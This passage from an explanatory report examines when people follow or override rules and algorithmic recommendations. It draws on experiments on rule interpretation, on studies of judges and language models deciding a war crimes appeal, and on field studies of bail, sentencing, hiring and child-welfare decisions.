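
An overseer could also reasonably prefer a binding rule that people can read, even if it never led to a more accurate judgment. In the apartment experiments, being able to work out the model's prediction didn't improve people's estimates. But a patient may want to know in advance who will see their record, because that affects what they tell a doctor. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues make a related point about courts, where policymakers may demand a transparent model to ensure judicial decisions don't depend on race.

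But people can't always predict a rule's result by reading it. Anyone who applies the apartment formula correctly gets the same price, while two overseers who read the records rule may disagree about whether a paramedic treating the patient counts as a third party, and each may be sure the meaning is obvious.

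## Do people follow a rule they think gives the wrong result?

Suppose two overseers agree that the paramedic is a third party, and both think withholding the record would be a mistake. One withholds it anyway because the rule forbids release, and the other releases it. They interpret the rule the same way but disagree about whether to obey it when it seems to give the wrong result. The reasons for obeying statistical rules are quite different from the reasons for obeying normative ones.

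### Departing from a rule that is right 70% of the time

Someone who thinks a statistical rule is wrong about a case has made a competing forecast. They can then ask which forecast is more likely to be correct, and it is the rule's more often than they might expect.

Suppose a formula predicts which of two things will happen and is right in 70 of every 100 cases. A person using it knows it will be wrong about 30 times and wants to catch some of those errors. If they override it in 30 of the 100 cases but can't tell which predictions are wrong, they will correct about 9 errors and create about 21, lowering their accuracy from 70% to about 58%.

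People who can partly tell when a formula is wrong may still reduce accuracy by overriding it. Suppose a formula gets 70 of 100 predictions right, and a person doubts 60% of its wrong predictions and 30% of its right ones. The doubts are informative, because they are twice as likely when the formula is wrong. But acting on every doubt would correct 18 errors (60% of 30) and introduce 21 (30% of 70), reducing accuracy from 70% to 67%. Acting on doubts improves accuracy only if they are more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as likely when this formula is wrong. With a formula that is right 90% of the time, they would have to be more than nine times as likely.

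The allocators at Tapestry seem to have fallen short of this standard, since results got worse when they overruled the sales forecast they could read. But an allocator who knows that a shop will close for repairs next week should ignore a forecast based on its past sales. Such a fact rarely comes up when the forecast is right, so it easily meets the standard, while vague unease about a number usually doesn't.

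### The truck in the park

A normative rule has no hit rate, so this calculation can't be applied to it directly. Legal philosophers have instead argued about what such a rule covers. In 1958, H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart thought the rule's words were enough to settle most cases. People might argue about roller skates, but the ban plainly covers an ordinary car, and nobody needs moral reasoning to see this. Fuller asked about a working truck from the Second World War that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but if the rule is meant to keep visitors safe, putting the truck on a pedestal doesn't conflict with that purpose. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without considering its purpose.

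Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, treated this partly as a question about how people think. In one experiment, 200 volunteers read four short stories, each about a different rule. One rule banned shoes in a house to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes violates the text of this rule but not its purpose, and a guest with muddy bare feet does the reverse. The other stories involved vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class.

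Participants judged that a person had violated the rule about 62% of the time when that person had broken only its text, and about 22% of the time when that person had defeated only its purpose. Participants with legal training showed the same pattern. So the text counted for more than the purpose, as Hart would have expected, but participants still excused a plain breach of the text more than a third of the time.

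In another study, 272 volunteers considered a restaurant that had banned dogs after one customer's dog ran about and barked. The owner wanted to avoid bothering other customers. Each volunteer judged four of eight cases, including these:

| What the customer brought | Share who thought the customer broke the rule |
|---|---|
| A badly behaved dog | 96% |
| A quiet dog that looks like a toy | 90% |
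| A guide dog | 48% |
| A stuffed dog | 44% |
| A robot dog | 27% |
| A cat | 23% |
| A goldfish | 7% |

Participants thought the quiet dog and the guide dog were both clearly dogs, and that both bothered other customers about equally little. Yet 90% thought the quiet dog broke the rule, and only 48% thought the guide dog did, so neither the rule's text nor its stated purpose can explain the difference. Perhaps participants knew that guide dogs are normally allowed where other dogs aren't, or felt that a blind customer had too good a reason to count as a rule-breaker. The paramedic's request is rather like the guide dog case, because many people would recognise the reason for an exception even though the rule doesn't mention one.

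### Breaking a rule and deserving blame

People may also say "she didn't break the rule" when they mean "she did nothing wrong". To examine this, Struchiner and colleagues had 364 people rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule. Some also rated, at the same time, whether the person deserved moral blame.

| Kind of case | No question about blame | With a question about blame |
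|---|---|---|
| Broke only the text | 3.46 | 4.58 |
| Defeated only the purpose | 3.54 | 3.45 |

Participants treated the two kinds of case alike unless they were also asked about blame, in which case they were more inclined to count a harmless breach of the text as a violation. Struchiner and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which fit the data. People's idea of a rule may include its moral purpose as well as its wording, and the blame question may prompt them to separate the two. Or their idea of a rule may be purely textual, and the blame question gives them another place to express their moral view.

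How strictly people seem to read a rule depends partly on what else a researcher asks them. The muddy-feet experiment also asked separate questions about text and purpose, which may have made its participants' answers look closer to Hart's view than they otherwise would have. If the hospital asks an overseer only whether the rule permits release, the answer may partly reflect whether the overseer thinks release would be good.

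None of these experiments required anyone to follow a rule. A participant could think that the guide dog breaks the restaurant's rule and still let it in. The experiments tested how people decide whether a rule covers a case, which is only the first of the overseer's two decisions. The participants were mostly Brazilian, and several of the rules were household or classroom rules rather than laws.

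### Lawyers, laypeople and the need to agree

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) extended the research to 15 countries, with 5,794 participants across its studies. People generally relied more on a rule's letter than on its spirit, though how much more varied markedly between countries. Legal experts relied on the letter more than laypeople did, because they were more inclined to set aside their moral opinion of what the person had done. The smaller Brazilian experiment had found the same broad pattern among people with and without legal training, but with only 200 participants it could easily have missed a difference in strength between the two groups.

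Hannikainen and colleagues also tested whether the need to coordinate makes people read rules literally. In a game for two players who couldn't communicate, players stuck more closely to a rule's literal meaning when they had an incentive to give the same answer. If I have to guess whether a stranger thinks a guide dog breaks a rule against dogs in restaurants, I may not know how they feel about blind customers, but I know that we have both read the rule's wording.

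The game supports the idea that people read rules literally partly because others can predict the result. However, its players had a reason to match each other but none to reach a good decision, so they would presumably have matched on a foolish reading too if it had been the obvious one.

### Judges, precedent and sympathy

Experiments with real judges come closer to the overseer's task, because a judge has to decide a case and not just classify an act. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The judges read briefs from both sides, which focused on one point of law. The researchers varied a precedent (an earlier decision on a similar question) and the defendant's personal characteristics, which had no legal bearing on his guilt.

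The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45%. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would have the larger effect. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal considerations and policy, but not the defendant's characteristics. However, Spamann and Klöhn had only about eight judges for each combination of precedent and defendant, and they deliberately used a weak precedent, which a judge could set aside without defying the law.

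A larger version of the experiment dealt with both problems. *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) reports results from 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The legal question was what counts as aiding and abetting war crimes, which the tribunal's statute forbids but doesn't define. The defendant was either a regretful, conciliatory Croat or a hateful, nationalist Serb. Outside the United States, some judges now received a very strong precedent for overturning the conviction, a disguised version of the real court's decision on the same facts. Others received a later decision that rejected that precedent's reasoning at length.

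Even so, the effect of precedent was barely detectable. Spamann and colleagues estimate that it was smaller than the effect of the defendant's character, and their data rule out that it was much larger. It was also smaller than the effect of an arbitrary number (10, 25 or 40 years) in an example that judges saw before choosing a prison sentence.

These results don't show that judges ignore the law whenever they dislike it. Two panels of the real tribunal had reached opposite conclusions about aiding and abetting, so a conscientious judge could have decided either way. Spamann and colleagues accept that in many situations the law's effect seems beyond doubt. The experiment also didn't establish which outcome each judge thought was right. A judge who found the hateful defendant's lawyer less convincing may have felt no conflict between the precedent and their own opinion, and would have been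 surprised to learn that the defendant's character had influenced them.

The effect of sympathy may also depend on the case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They varied which party deserved sympathy, what the law was, and whether it was a rule (such as a speed limit) or a standard (such as a duty to drive with reasonable care). They found no evidence that sympathy mattered, and at best weak evidence that the law mattered or that rules constrained judges more than standards did. The weak effect of law has therefore appeared in two quite different cases, but the effect of sympathy in only one.

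### Students and language models follow the precedent

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares 31 of the federal judges with 91 students at elite US law schools who did the same war crimes experiment. The students followed the precedent rather than their sympathies, while the judges did the reverse.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the case to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. As with the students, precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. They also tried to make it decide more like a human judge by changing its instructions, but failed.

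| Who decided | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 US federal judges (Spamann and Klöhn) | Not detectable | Large |
| 299 judges in seven countries (Spamann and colleagues) | Barely detectable | Probably larger than the law's |
| 61 US federal judges, car accident (Klerman and Spamann) | Weak at best | Not detectable |
| 91 law students (*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making*) | Strong | Not detectable |
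| GPT-4o (Posner and Saran) | Strong | Not detectable |

(The rows for judges partly overlap, because the seven-country results include American judges from the original experiment.)

The students' result seems to conflict with the finding that legal experts read rules more literally than laypeople. Perhaps people learn to put the text first in law school, then learn how much room for interpretation it leaves over years of deciding cases. The tasks were also very different. Judging whether someone wore shoes in a house takes a few seconds, while a lawyer can find many arguments in a precedent about war crimes.

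In a 2026 lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described another experiment, on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. He suggested this strength might also be a weakness, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. Developers train language models on the formal reasoning in published opinions, which he called the "official story" of the law, so a model may learn how judges justify decisions but not how they reach them.

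Sympathy can affect AI judgments too. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five newer language models and found that they were less swayed than people by someone's prestige, but more prone to the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because they have been wronged. Courts also cannot rely on language models to interpret a text consistently. According to the University of Chicago Law School, a federal appellate judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that changing the format of such a question can change a model's answer substantially.

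The hospital's learned model recommends the compassionate exception, but a real system might not. If it behaved like GPT-4o in the war crimes case, it might recommend refusing the paramedic, leaving only the overseer's own sympathy in favour of release.

### Reasons to follow a rule that seems wrong

Any rule about a type of action will sometimes give a bad result. A ban on driving after drinking stops some drivers who would have been safe and allows some who are dangerous when sober. Lawmakers know this and pass the ban anyway, so one bad result doesn't show that the rule is mistaken.

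As Struchiner and colleagues explain, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gives two practical reasons for judges to apply the text of a rule even when they think the result is wrong. Doing so is quicker and cheaper than looking for the best solution in every case. It may also lead to fewer mistakes overall, because weighing everything is hard and judges who try will often get it wrong.

The second reason is similar to the arithmetic of the 70% formula. Suppose every records request has a right answer, and refusing is right for 95 requests in 100. Making an exception whenever the overseer has doubts would reduce mistakes only if those doubts were more than 19 times as likely when refusing was wrong as when it was right. The overconfident participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments showed that people can feel certain without having this kind of accuracy.

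Coordination is a separate reason to follow a rule, and it holds even if everyone has good judgment and good intentions, because such people still disagree about what is right. If each overseer follows their own view, a patient can't know who will see their record, and a paramedic can't know whether it is worth asking for it. The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin say that people who were angels but not gods would still need rules. They would mean well but wouldn't know everything, and a settled text would tell them what to expect from one another.

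### Reasons to make an exception

A simple count of mistakes treats them all as equally serious. If wrongly refusing a paramedic is ten times as bad as wrongly releasing a record, the overseer's doubts need to be only 1.9 times as likely when refusing is wrong as when it is right, rather than 19 times. An overseer with ordinary judgment might manage that. But the ratio of ten is a moral judgment, and a patient with good reason to fear disclosure might put it below one.

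The hospital's reasons also differ from the overseer's. A hospital that can't tell in advance which staff will make good exceptions has a reason to forbid them all. But for an overseer who has checked the caller's identity and knows that the patient is unconscious and allergic to something, the average quality of other people's exceptions is a weak reason to make a decision that is almost certainly bad. People who make bad exceptions also think their own case is different. That is a good reason to check the facts again, but it gets weaker as the checks confirm them.

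The argument from coordination depends on what people expect. If nearly everyone assumes that an ambulance crew can see a patient's allergies, refusing the paramedic would be the surprising decision. The even split over the guide dog shows that an overseer may think an exception is obvious when half the public would disagree.

Fuller's appeal to purpose may help the overseer less than it seems to. Struchiner and colleagues point out that an ambulance driving through the park increases the risk of an accident, so the purpose of the ban supports keeping it out. The reason to let it in is that saving a life matters more. Similarly, if the records rule exists to protect confidentiality, releasing the record defeats its purpose as well as breaking its text. The overseer can't honestly say that the rule, properly understood, never applied, only that something else outweighed it. Struchiner and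 colleagues deliberately chose cases in which a rule's purpose and general morality supported the same decision, so their results are little evidence of how people decide when the two conflict.

The experiments can't show which overseer is right. Most people count a harmless breach of the text as a violation, but that doesn't make obedience the right choice, and the judges' apparent sympathy for one defendant doesn't make sympathy a good reason to free him. The coordination game helps explain why literal readings are attractive, but it doesn't show whether the hospital should value agreement above a patient's treatment. Schauer's claim that following the text leads to fewer mistakes is factual, but the appeals experiments couldn't test it because they had no agreed right answer to score the judges against.

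If sympathy for irrelevant traits decides who gets an exception, two patients with the same need may be treated differently, which is a reason to distrust exceptions. But a strict rule can prevent this only if it constrains the people who apply it, and in these experiments the law constrained experienced judges rather little. The judges' written reasons gave no sign of this. An overseer could likewise cite the records rule when refusing a brusque caller and the patient's welfare when helping a polite one, and believe both explanations.

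## What do professionals do when they may override an algorithm?

The judges in the appeals experiments knew that their answers would not send anyone to prison. Courts, employers and child-protection agencies have records of real decisions in which a professional saw an algorithm's recommendation but, like the hospital overseer, had the final say.

### How often do they override?

Much of the evidence comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city's algorithm, a scoring rule that judges could read, added up points for facts such as age at first arrest, past convictions and pending charges, turned the totals into risk scores from 1 to 6, and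 recommended release or detention.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of a similar tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between cash bail, which the defendant must pay to go free, and a "signature bond", which requires no deposit.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examined how judges in Virginia used an algorithm in sentencing. The algorithm recommends alternatives to prison or jail for nonviolent offenders it rates as low-risk. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm scores each report from 1 to 20 and labels the riskiest "mandatory", but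 a worker can reject the label with a supervisor's approval.

| Setting | Recommendation | How often professionals departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Detain | 54% |
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Release | 12% |
| Bail, Dane County | Cash bail | 48% |
| Bail, Dane County | Signature bond | 11% |
| Sentencing, Virginia | Alternative to prison or jail | More than half |
| Child-welfare hotline, Allegheny County | Investigate ("mandatory") | 34% |

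(The Dane County percentages come from counts in a preprint of the same article, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), for the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.)

In both bail courts, judges rejected about half of the strict recommendations and only about one in nine of the lenient ones. But the mid-Atlantic algorithm recommended detention in only 16% of cases, so out of every 100 defendants, about 9 went free against its advice and about 10 stayed in jail against it, including people who couldn't pay the bail the judge had set. In Virginia, judges often locked people up when the algorithm recommended against it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, notes that several other studies report frequent overrides.

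The recommendations still influenced decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. In Virginia, offenders who scored just low enough for the lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. People just above and just below a cut-off pose almost the same risk, so the recommendation itself probably caused these differences. In Allegheny County, hotline workers investigated 58% of the riskiest reports before the county introduced the algorithm and 71% afterwards.

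### What an override rate leaves out

Professionals can disagree with an algorithm without having seen its recommendation, so a 54% override rate isn't necessarily evidence of algorithm aversion. In the Dane County trial, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. In the cases without it, the judge's decision differed from the algorithm's 30% of the time. Seeing the recommendation reduced this to about 25%. Most of the apparent overrides therefore reflect a difference of opinion that existed before the judge saw the recommendation.

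These studies also don't compare the algorithm with a human adviser, so they can't separate algorithm aversion from egocentric discounting.

A judge can agree with all of an algorithm's predictions and still override it, if the judge accepts a different level of risk. Suppose the judge and the algorithm rank 100 defendants in the same order, from safest to riskiest. If the algorithm recommends detaining the riskiest 20 and the judge is willing to detain only 10, the judge will override it ten times.

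The hardest problem is that researchers see only some of the outcomes. If a judge releases people against the algorithm's advice, the court will learn how many of them miss a hearing or get arrested again, but if the judge detains people whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns what they would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have a recorded outcome.

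Angelova and colleagues calculated what share of judges did worse than the algorithm under two extreme assumptions about the people in jail, whose outcomes are missing. One was that all of them would have behaved well if released, and the other was that all of them would have offended or missed court. The possible share ranged from 0% to 98% of judges, so we can learn almost nothing from the raw records alone about whether the overrides were any good.

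### Comparing judges with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues were able to narrow this range because cases went to whichever judge was on shift, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. To illustrate their method with made-up numbers, suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those released miss court or get arrested again. A fair comparison is with an algorithm that also releases 80%, choosing those with the lowest risk scores.

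Nobody knows how often that low-score group would misbehave if everyone in it were released, because judges detained some of its members. But we can estimate the rate by comparing judges who released different shares of the group. If 14% misbehaved under judges who released 90% of the group, and 15% under judges who released 95%, then releasing everyone would probably lead to about 16%. The judge in the example has a rate of 18%, so the overrides seem to have added 2 percentage points.

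In the real data, judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct, on average, than the algorithm would have produced at the same release rates. That is about 15% above the usual level. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. (The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify which judges these were.)

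This method depends on extrapolating correctly to a judge who releases the whole group, though several ways of extrapolating gave similar results. It also assumes that judges were trying to prevent missed hearings and new arrests. The law in that city allows bail judges to pursue only those aims, but some may have had others.

The Dane County researchers used random assignment to deal with the missing outcomes. Suppose the judge decides 1,000 cases without the algorithm's recommendation and releases 750 people on a signature bond, and the police later arrest 150 of them again. In another 1,000 cases, the judge sees the recommendation and releases 740 people on a signature bond, and the police later arrest 130 of them again. The judge has released 600 people who were not arrested again in the first group and 610 in the second.

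Cases were randomly chosen to come with the recommendation, so the two groups should contain about the same number of harmless people. The judge must therefore have imposed unnecessary cash bail on 10 fewer people in the second group, in addition to wrongly releasing 20 fewer. That makes 30 fewer mistakes, which we can calculate without knowing how anyone given cash bail would have behaved without it.

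In the trial of 1,891 cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. They also didn't seem to make the judge better at recognizing which recommendations to reject. These results are interim, and according to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), they describe only one judge's record.

The algorithm never decided a case alone in the trial, so the researchers could only calculate limits on how well it would have done. They still concluded that it would have done worse than the judge, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who didn't need it. A large language model would also have done worse than the judge.

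The Dane County result seems to contradict the one from the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm beat most judges. One reason is that the two algorithms differed in strictness. In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm recommended releasing 84% of defendants and judges released 83%, so the comparison mainly measured how well each distinguished safe defendants from risky ones. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. With a more lenient cut-off, the same risk scores might have done better.

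Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the case for the judge gets stronger as one gives more weight to the harm of unnecessary cash bail relative to that of a wrongful release. The Dane County judge may also have been unusually good, like the top 10% of judges in the other city.

### Hiring managers who ignored a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruit for the same low-skilled service job, which is similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they wanted. The study measured success mainly by how long new workers stayed. Half of them left within about 99 days, often after weeks of paid training.

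For each hire, the researchers counted one exception for every better-rated applicant left without a job. Suppose four green applicants and four lower-rated yellow applicants compete for two jobs. Hiring two yellows would make eight exceptions, the most possible, because each hire passes over four greens. Hiring one green and one yellow would make three exceptions, for an exception rate of 3/8, or 38%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

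Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location and found that an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with workers staying about 6% less time. This is the opposite of what we would expect if managers made exceptions only when they had information the test didn't capture, because those who made more exceptions would then have hired better workers. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

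Some applicants whom managers passed over were hired a month or more later, so we can see how long they stayed, which is usually unknown for people who are passed over. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than that applicant did, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow applicant stayed about 4% longer, but that difference could be chance.

The data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would seem to have ignored the test. The results held when the researchers looked only at groups with enough green applicants to fill every job, where this is less likely to have happened. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers, but exceptions showed no sign of raising output per hour in the firms that recorded it.

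### Information the algorithm lacks

The best argument for letting people override an algorithm is that they may have information that the algorithm lacks. Economists call this private information, even if anyone in the office could read it in a file. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, it included a description of the charges, where the defendant lived and notes from a pretrial services officer. Judges there usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, so few can have relied on an impression of the defendant in person.

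The judges who beat the algorithm had about as much experience as the others and overrode it about as often, in similar-looking cases. To find out what they did differently, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted judges' release decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than their model and would have made better decisions by consistently applying their own habits and ignoring everything else.

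The records show some of the reasons the weaker judges erred. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors in the officer's notes, which predict more. They also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

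In a survey, the weaker judges said they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones emphasised mental health, substance abuse and money. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. *Man and machine* calls the evidence on how the two groups use information suggestive, because there were only 62 judges.

Workers at the Allegheny County hotline seem to have used private information well, judging by their decisions during a software fault. For more than a year after the county introduced its algorithm in 2016, the algorithm received some incorrect data, often zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and checked whether workers had followed the incorrect scores on their screens or the correct ones, which they couldn't see.

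Workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the scores they were shown. They rejected the "mandatory" label on 34% of all reports that carried it, but on 43% of those that carried it by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. When social workers visited these families, they offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low and to 15% of the others.

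Those visits only partly solve the problem of missing outcomes, because nobody visited the families whose reports the workers had dismissed. The comparison with the correct scores doesn't have this gap, since the researchers could recalculate a score whether or not anyone had investigated the report.

The workers were better at spotting danger that the algorithm had missed than at spotting false alarms. Except among the very highest scores, they investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as other reports with the same displayed score. They still investigated 57% of the reports that were mistakenly labeled "mandatory", though some of these may have deserved investigation for other reasons.

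De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the call and look up the correct records for themselves, and that they had learned the job before the algorithm existed. That makes them quite different from participants in the chatbot experiments, who had trouble recognising false answers when they had no firm view of their own. The study shows that workers noticed when a faulty algorithm disagreed with records they could read, but not that they could have outperformed a properly working one. Similarly, the hospital overseer could notice if the system recorded a caller as a paramedic when nothing in the call suggested this, but would need access to the call as well as the system's summary.

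### Different aims

Before courts widely adopted risk assessment algorithms, researchers expected large benefits. Stevenson and Doleac cite a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which letting an algorithm decide who stays in jail before trial cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. Virginia's results were much less impressive. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for the risk assessment with those who weren't, before and after the state introduced it. Because they measured reoffending across the whole group, they didn't have to decide whether each override was right.

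Sentences got longer for offenders with high scores and shorter for those with low ones, but the overall use of prison and jail for nonviolent offenders didn't change. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Part of the explanation is that judges didn't want to lock up young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the risk score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how sentences for offenders under 23 changed relative to those for older offenders, and what would have happened if judges had always followed the algorithm:

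| Change for young offenders, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always followed the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of prison or jail | Up 4 percentage points | Up 15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | Up 12% | Up 53% |

A researcher who scored these judges only on reoffending would count many of their overrides as errors. But reoffending, which the algorithm predicts, is only one of the things a judge has to consider in sentencing. A judge could accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence would be unjust.

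Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the same reluctance affects bail decisions, so earlier research may have exaggerated how badly judges predict. This would be a good objection to the finding that 90% of bail judges do worse than the algorithm, but Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they looked at defendants by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge. If leniency towards the young explained most of the gap, the gap should have shrunk among defendants of similar age. Judges may still have had aims that don't follow any of these categories.

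### Who benefits from overrides?

People can also use their discretion to favour some groups, even if the algorithm treats everyone alike. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how judges in Kentucky responded to a risk assessment that the state introduced to make bail fairer. They ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities in release grew, and the total number of releases ultimately did not increase.

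Overrides by individual judges were only part of the cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues, citing the same research, add that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. A statewide gap can therefore grow even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike, because white defendants are more likely to live where judges accept lenient advice. Training each judge to treat defendants consistently wouldn't remove that part of the gap.

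In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the risk assessment changed racial disparities statewide, although they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts that seemed to rely on the assessment most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. The simulations suggest that following the algorithm every time might have slightly increased racial disparities.

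The hotline workers showed no such pattern. After the algorithm was introduced, they investigated slightly fewer reports about Black children and slightly more about white children. Among the riskiest reports, the poverty of a family's neighbourhood did not appear to affect how often they investigated.

Leniency towards young offenders in Virginia was selective too, but many people would defend it. Statistics can show whether professionals override an algorithm more often for one group and whether those overrides improve predictions, but whether the group deserves different treatment is a moral question. Race isn't a good reason to refuse someone bail, but people disagree about whether youth is a good reason for leniency. A court's overall override rate would hide both patterns. Similarly, a hospital that wanted to detect favouritism would have to compare how its overseers treat similar requests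 from different kinds of patient.

### Who gets the blame?

In interviews, judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would have done no harm. This is because newspapers may name the judge after a wrongful release, while nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released. Judges who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to be stricter than they think is right.

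An algorithm's recommendation can reduce that pressure by giving the judge something to cite in defense of a decision. Virginia also introduced a risk assessment for sex offenders. It was designed only to allow longer sentences for those with high scores, but sentences for sex offenders became shorter on average, and fewer of them went to prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically if they were lenient and the person reoffended. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender who featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. Another possible explanation is that the scores persuaded judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought.

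Albright has stronger evidence that recommendations influence decisions apart from the information they contain. In a natural experiment, bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding the recommendations changed judges' decisions even though the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common.

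If judges had cared only about the predicted risk, the recommendations should have made little difference. Albright suggests that the recommendations make mistakes less damaging for judges, who can share responsibility with the algorithm. But a recommendation is also easier to use than a score, so a busy judge who isn't sure whether a 4 out of 6 is high might follow it without thinking about blame.

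Public scrutiny can also push judges to follow strict recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Someone who looked only at how often judges followed those recommendations might have mistaken the increase for a drop in algorithm aversion.

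These judges may have been protecting themselves rather than trusting the algorithm more. When they followed a recommendation to detain, the person couldn't reoffend outside jail, and they could defend the decision by citing the algorithm's advice. A judge who released someone against that advice would have neither protection.

The hospital overseer is in a more awkward position, because they could cite the written rule to defend refusing the paramedic or the model to defend releasing the record. If the overseer refuses and the patient dies, the family may ask why the overseer ignored the model. If the overseer releases the record to an impostor, the patient may ask why the overseer broke the rule, and "the system recommended it" could sound like a poor excuse. How much the model's recommendation protects the overseer will depend partly on whether the hospital has told staff in advance that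 they may rely on it to make an exception.

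## What helps people decide well when two sources disagree?

When a rule and a model contradict each other, an overseer could cite either one. Most experiments on algorithmic advice don't test this situation, because they give participants a single adviser whose advice they weigh against their own opinion. *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?* (Pal, Chua and Banerjee, 2025) describes its experiment as one of the earliest in which an algorithm contradicts human experts.

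### Contradictory investment advice

The 804 participants had some interest or experience in stock market investing. They imagined making an important investment decision using a website that showed two recommendations for the same stock side by side. In half of the cases, an algorithm recommended buying and a group of human analysts recommended selling. In the other half, the recommendations were reversed. Participants rated how strongly they intended to follow each recommendation, from 1 to 7.

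The average intention to follow the advice was 3.98 for the algorithm and 3.73 for the analysts, both just below the midpoint of the scale. People who approved of using algorithms for investment decisions intended to follow the algorithm much more than people who didn't (4.71 against 2.98). People with a favourable view of human experts were more inclined to follow the analysts than people without one (4.42 against 2.99). People who were more willing to take risks rated both recommendations higher.

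The link between attitudes and intentions is less informative than it looks, because participants rated both in the same questionnaire and the questions were very similar. Someone who has just said they would like to follow the algorithm will probably also say that using algorithms is a good idea.

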